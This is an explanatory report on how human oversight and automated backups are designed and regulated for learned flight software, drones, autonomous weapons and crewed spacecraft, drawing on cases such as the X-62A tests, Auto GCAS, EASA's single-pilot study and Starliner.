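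*Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues, describes an industry standard, ASTM F3269, in which engineers put a trusted monitor and trusted recovery functions around a complex function they can't fully verify, such as learned software. The software can then make unpredictable choices, but only within limits the monitor enforces.

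A monitor that prevents collisions may still let the mission fail. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that earlier systems mostly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, and proposes also checking whether the vehicle has enough resources left to finish its task. The paper is about cars, but the problem is worse for aircraft. A drone could use so much fuel avoiding obstacles that it can no longer reach a runway.

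The best-known flight tests of learned controllers used the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified so that experimental software can fly it. Machine-learning agents first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 they flew simulated dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. If the experimental software exceeded safety limits, the aircraft could disconnect it and return control to the safety pilots on board, who could also disconnect it themselves. DARPA, which ran the programme, said in 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to disconnect the software during the dogfights.

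The tests combined automatic limits, which can catch a dangerous command faster than a person can, with a safety pilot, who may notice a problem that nobody wrote a limit for. The result is an impressive demonstration that learned software can fly a fighter close to another aircraft, but it is much weaker evidence of how often such software would fail.

### What a safety pilot proves

The X-62A programme made 21 test flights in under a year, and its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that time. Even if the software had stayed the same and no flight had needed a rescue, the true rate at which flights need one could plausibly be as high as 3/21, or one in seven. Because the software changed so much, the later versions were tested on even fewer flights. Run-time assurance helps because the monitor can stay the same while the engineers change everything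 else.

A safety pilot can make a test acceptably safe without showing that the software would be safe alone. If the software fails dangerously once in 1,000 flights and the safety pilot catches 99% of those failures, there will be one accident in 100,000 flights. Without the pilot, there will be 100 times as many. A programme could easily fly for years without an accident even though its software is far from safe enough to fly unsupervised.

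Intervention counts are more informative than accident counts, but they need interpreting. A cautious pilot may take over from software that was about to correct itself, while one who trusts the software may not intervene even in a near miss. Engineers can replay each intervention in a simulator to estimate what the software would have done next. They also have to count the ordinary things a safety pilot does, such as rejecting a take-off in bad weather or answering an unexpected radio call, because if the software can't do these, the test covered only part of the pilot's job.

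The same caution applies to Merlin, an American company that is developing software to fly existing types of aircraft and also tests it with pilots on board. A flight in which the pilots never touch the controls is encouraging, but to justify flying without pilots, the company would need many such flights with the same software, in conditions as difficult as those it will face in service.

Safety pilots in a test programme are also unusually good at supervising the software, because they are specialists who expect trouble and know what it is supposed to do. An airline pilot who supervised the same software every day would probably become complacent, so a rescue rate from the test programme would overstate how often such a pilot would save the aircraft.

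### When the backup is wrong

In the worked example, a 5g pull-up leaves a margin of 850 feet. If the aircraft can manage only 4g, it needs about 450 feet more, which the margin covers. At 3g it needs about 1,300 feet more and hits the ground. An error of 1,000 feet in the terrain map or the measured height would also use up the margin. The backup needs accurate sensors, a correct model of the aircraft and enough control power to pull up.

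A bad sensor could make the backup dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues note that Auto GCAS must not roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground if the inertial navigation system fails. The system therefore runs hardware and software checks. Checks of this kind can detect components that have stopped sending regular signals and readings outside a reasonable range. MCAS, the 737 MAX software, lacked adequate checks and pushed the nose down on a single false reading.

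Switching the backup off when a sensor fails avoids this danger but removes the protection, possibly when the pilot needs it most. On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16 disappeared at night off the country's east coast. The pilot had reported a mission computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, and Taiwan's air force pressed the United States to speed up installation.

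Two former F-16 pilots disagreed about how much Auto GCAS would help. One told NOWnews that having the system earlier might have prevented several of Taiwan's F-16 crashes. The other, a former instructor, warned against blaming this loss on its absence, because Auto GCAS uses data from the mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed. If he is right about the design, the fault that blinded the pilot would also have disabled the backup. The system could still be well worth fitting because it works well when pilots pass out, which is a separate problem.

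Interference with satellite navigation could cause a similar failure. Auto GCAS combines GPS data with its terrain map, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. False position data has already caused false terrain warnings on airliners. A crew can ignore a false warning, but an automatic system would respond to the same error by pulling up. Any airline version would need a way to confirm the aircraft's height above the ground without satellites.

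### Who should have the final say

US aviation rules make the pilot in command "the final authority" over the aircraft. The argument for this is that the pilot may have information the software lacks, such as that a sensor is broken or that a danger shown on the map isn't there. But an unconscious or disoriented pilot can't make these judgments, which is the argument for letting the machine overrule the pilot.

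Auto GCAS recovers the aircraft unless the pilot cancels the recovery. This works well when the pilot is unconscious. It works less well when the pilot is awake but spatially disoriented, and may fight a correct recovery.

Whether to let pilots override an automatic pull-up depends on whether they would cancel more fatal false pull-ups or more necessary ones. Suppose that 98 of 100 pull-ups are necessary and two are false, and that a false one is fatal unless the pilot cancels it. Cancelling both false ones saves two aircraft, but if pilots also cancel more than two of the necessary ones, the override causes more losses than it prevents. Most false pull-ups wouldn't be fatal, which strengthens the case against an override. However, pilots might refuse to switch on a system they can't cancel, and then it would save nobody.

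The most reasonable arrangement is to assign authority according to the situation, mainly by how much time is left. If the aircraft will be unrecoverable in two seconds and independent sensors agree, the machine should act without waiting for approval. If there are minutes left, a person should decide, because there is time to check the sensors. However, a computer usually has to determine which situation applies. The F-35 that crashed at Eielson changed its control laws because its sensors wrongly indicated that it was on the ground.

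The question is harder when the pilot is remote. Sarathy and colleagues ask whether a person who can't intervene while the software is making decisions is still the final authority, and whether the software may break a rule in an emergency, as a pilot may. If the radio link is down or the decision takes less time than the signal, the remote pilot has formal authority but can't use it, and the people who set the software's limits before the flight have already made the decision.

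## What regulators assume about the human safeguard

A rule can give a person the authority to intervene without ensuring that the intervention will work. Some rules require only that a person is present and has a way to intervene, while others require evidence that the person can succeed. After the 737 MAX accidents, Congress moved the airliner rules towards requiring such evidence by calling for realistic pilot response times in safety assessments. The rules on crew size, AI, drones, weapons and spacecraft vary widely, and several were still proposals in late 2026.

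### One pilot at the controls of an airliner

Aviation medicine already includes an estimate of how well one pilot can replace another. Under the "1% rule", a pilot may fly in a two-pilot crew if the risk of sudden incapacitation is no more than 1% a year, or about one in a million per hour. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, explains the reasoning in its medical manual. About a tenth of a flight is so critical that a pilot's collapse could cause a crash, and the second pilot is assumed to fail to take over once in 100 such cases:

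1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

This matches the usual target for large airliners. With only one pilot, a collapse at any point in the flight would leave nobody to land the aircraft. To meet the same target, the automation would have to land it safely in 999 out of 1,000 such cases.

Manufacturers have proposed a smaller change, called extended minimum crew operations, in which one of the two pilots on board flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. Airlines now put a third or fourth pilot on long flights so that two can always be at the controls. EASA, the European regulator, commissioned a study of this idea and of single-pilot operations, in which one pilot flies the whole way.

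Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) presented the Dutch and German aerospace centres' risk assessment in June, in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*. EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, a level of safety equivalent to that of today's two-pilot crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The hazards that current cockpits could not adequately reduce included incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the lack of a colleague to cross-check the pilot's actions, according to the trade publication AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

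These hazards make each other worse. If the lone pilot falls asleep or collapses, the colleague who would have noticed is in bed. Even when something wakes that colleague, people often think slowly for several minutes after waking. The captain of Air France Flight 447 probably returned from his rest too late to help, and that flight had two pilots at the controls while he was away.

IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' unions, also lists workload and security among the risks. The security risk of leaving one pilot alone became clear in 2015, when the copilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board.

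Manufacturers argue that the cruise is usually quiet, automation already does most of the flying, and a well-rested pilot will be better prepared for the landing. The study used current cockpits as its reference, so it doesn't rule out better ones. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research. IFALPA replies that automation can make two pilots safer but can't compensate for removing one. Both sides have a financial interest, since airlines would save money by employing fewer pilots.

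The study supports the unions' opposition to making the change now, but not a permanent ban. It found that nobody had shown the arrangement to be as safe, not that it was dangerous. EASA is right to put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a pilot, because two-pilot crews have an excellent safety record. But equal safety will be hard to prove or disprove, since accident records don't show how often the second pilot prevents an accident.

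*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency had already moved its decision back from 2027 before the study ended. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that, before it reconsiders, EASA wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups. A second pilot now does much of this work.

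### How much authority to leave to people working with AI

EASA classifies AI systems partly by how much authority they leave to the person using them. Its 2024 guidance describes six levels.

| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers and analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Supports decisions | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out tasks under the person's direction | Full |
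| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts a person if necessary | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The designer's human-factors duties grow as the AI does more of the work. At Level 1, the designer must mainly ensure that people can understand the AI's output in time to use it. Level 2 adds duties for teamwork between the person and the AI, such as maintaining a shared understanding of the situation and handling errors by either one. In collaboration, they may also need to reallocate tasks as conditions change.

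When it released a third draft of the guidance, EASA explained that Level 3 includes operations in which the person is remote or absent. Relying on a person as the fallback is most worrying at Level 3A, because that person has little to do until an alert arrives.

EASA's first formal proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The agency opened a three-month consultation in November 2025 and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described the first document as a proposed amendment.

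The proposal responds to the section of the EU's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. One requirement is to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and the Act mentions the tendency to rely too much on the machine. The Act requires much more than a person's presence, but it doesn't set a minimum success rate for interventions.

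The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), a non-binding plan for developing the agency's approach, recommends introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in service. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because this can make it unclear who is responsible.

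EASA's "human-AI teaming" is compatible with that warning, because a designer can specify how a pilot and an AI exchange information without treating the AI as a colleague who shares the blame. EASA gives designers more detailed guidance on that exchange, while the FAA is clearer that responsibility stays with people. Neither the 2024 guidance nor the roadmap specifies how often a person must succeed in correcting the AI.

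### Drones without a conventional pilot

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight, and companies would no longer need a separate waiver for each kind of operation (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and sent the final text for White House review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final text was not public when Harrison wrote, so the duties it imposes may differ from those in the proposal.

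Under the proposal, the company operating the drones is responsible for complying with the rule. The company must appoint an operations supervisor, whom the FAA calls "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation of all unmanned aircraft" (quoted in Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*). The supervisor oversees the whole operation and makes sure the staff are properly trained.

A flight coordinator is closer to a conventional human fallback. The coordinator monitors flights live, intervenes when necessary and may oversee several aircraft, according to AirData, a drone software company. But SkyTrade, another company in the drone industry, says a flight needs a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions require one. If that reading is correct, the proposal doesn't assume every automated flight needs a human safeguard.

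Leaving some situations to automation could be safer than requiring a person who can't help. If a small drone has two seconds to avoid a power line, an on-board system is more likely to avoid it than a coordinator watching a dozen aircraft. But the manufacturer then has to show that the drone can handle the situations it leaves to automation. If the instructions require a coordinator, the manufacturer should also have to show that one person can deal with the expected number of simultaneous problems.

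Some duties in the proposal could make supervision more effective. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), companies would have to develop training programmes, keep detailed records, make sure that staff are fit for duty and adopt cybersecurity measures. But a record that a coordinator completed a course is weaker evidence of effective supervision than a test in which two drones need help at once without warning.

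### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The required judgment can therefore come before activation, when a commander decides where, when and against what to use the weapon.

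Officials sometimes describe the policy differently from how it is written. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't use that phrase or require a person to approve each attack. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the phrase falsely suggests continuous supervision, which even some conventional weapons lack. The criticism is fair, because many missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

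Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, the directive requires officials to verify that its interface, training and procedures "have been demonstrated" to allow the required judgement. Tests must include realistic conditions and possible enemy actions. The interface must clearly show the system's status and which actions the operator and the system each perform, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input.

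Some defensive weapons don't need this senior approval, including supervised systems that protect crewed ships or bases by firing at incoming objects during sudden or very large attacks. A missile detected 20 km away and flying at 300 metres per second arrives in about 67 seconds. If ten arrive together, the operator has less than seven seconds for each. The exemption makes sense because waiting for approval could be fatal, but it applies when supervision is especially difficult. These weapons must still undergo the directive's general testing.

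For a supervised weapon, the directive also requires that the operator be able to stop an attack, including after a failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is a better standard than requiring a stop button, because the button has to work in time. But the directive gives no number for the time available or the acceptable failure rate, so officials can disagree about whether a test met the standard.

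In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline fell in early September, but no new version appears to have been publicly announced. The memorandum also calls for military AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A Senate bill would prohibit the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, but NOTUS reported that the bill didn't explain what that judgement would involve.

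The Pentagon has had trouble putting its broader AI principles into practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office responsible for these principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

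These findings are a warning because Directive 3000.09 relies on monitoring to reveal when a weapon or its surroundings have changed enough to need new tests. Without that monitoring, the original demonstration of human judgement may no longer apply. The findings don't show that the Pentagon has broken the directive, because some projects were at an early stage and the survey included tools that aren't weapons.

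### Manual control of crewed spacecraft

NASA's human-rating requirements (NPR 8705.2C) require a crew to be able to control their spacecraft's path and orientation manually, except during the climb through the atmosphere if the forces and heat leave too little margin for manual control to be useful. Manual control means overriding the automatic guidance, so choosing from options the guidance offers doesn't count. Computers still turn the crew's hand movements into thruster commands.

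NASA also requires the spacecraft's handling to score between 1 and 3 on the Cooper–Harper scale, which pilots use to rate a vehicle from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). A score in that range means a pilot can achieve the desired result without much extra effort. This is direct evidence that a person can fly the vehicle, but good ratings with working thrusters don't show what the person can do after several have failed.

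Five of the 28 small manoeuvring thrusters on Boeing's Starliner failed as it approached the International Space Station on 6 June 2024 with astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on board. Wilmore took manual control, but he later told Ars Technica, a technology news site, that after the fourth failure he could no longer control the spacecraft's movement in every direction.

Mission control asked the astronaut flying Starliner to take his hands off the controls while it restarted the thrusters. Four of the five failed thrusters eventually recovered, and Starliner docked automatically. The astronaut's skill probably helped while the thrusters were failing, but manual control also needs working thrusters, and the rescue depended on engineers who could restore them from the ground.

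NASA brought Starliner back to Earth without its crew in September 2024, and it landed safely under automatic control. In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, partly because the spacecraft had temporarily lost manoeuvrability. The mission isn't evidence that either people or automation are better in general, because both used the same thrusters and each was useful at different times.

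NASA's inspector general reported in March 2026 that NASA and SpaceX disagree about how the requirement should apply to the company's Starship lunar lander. The Apollo landings are a strong argument for manual control, because the commander took over in the last part of all six. On Apollo 11, Neil Armstrong flew past a crater surrounded by boulders. Flight controllers on Earth could not have done this reliably because of the radio delay.

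However, modern sensors can detect boulders, and Starship is much taller than the Apollo lander. A manual mode also adds software to test and lets the crew interrupt a safe landing by mistake. The best way to settle the question would be to give astronauts and the automatic system the same failures in a realistic simulator, including bad sensor data and lost engines. If the crew saves landings that the automation loses, manual control is worth keeping even if the automation performs better in normal conditions.

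### Responsibility without control

A human safeguard can also affect who gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The operator can take the blame for a failure despite having had little real control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, after which public attention focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how the automation had shaped their task.

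Operators can still be at fault under this argument. The Predator B pilot at Nogales skipped a checklist, but blaming only him would have left the console's design unchanged. Blame can also discourage pilots from reporting problems, as it did with pilot-induced oscillations.

Naming a responsible person can still help when that person's control is imperfect, because someone who must answer for a flight has a reason to refuse an unsafe one, ask for better training and report faults. Without such a person, each organisation can blame another. At a 2025 hearing reported by Military Times, US congressman Don Bacon complained that the Pentagon often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

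This reply works best when the responsible person decides early enough to have a real choice. A commander who has studied a weapon's test results and can refuse to use it has considerable control, even if nobody can intervene after launch. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, considers the harder case of a commander who has only seconds to authorise an attack. That commander can fairly be held responsible for choosing to use the system in those conditions, but hardly for missing a hidden software error in that time.

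Part 108 would put more responsibility on the company, which chooses the drones, hires the staff and decides how many aircraft each person supervises. That matches responsibility to control better than blaming the coordinator on duty. But the operations supervisor could end up blamed for failures they had little control over if the company names them the final authority without giving them the power to ground the fleet or hire more staff.
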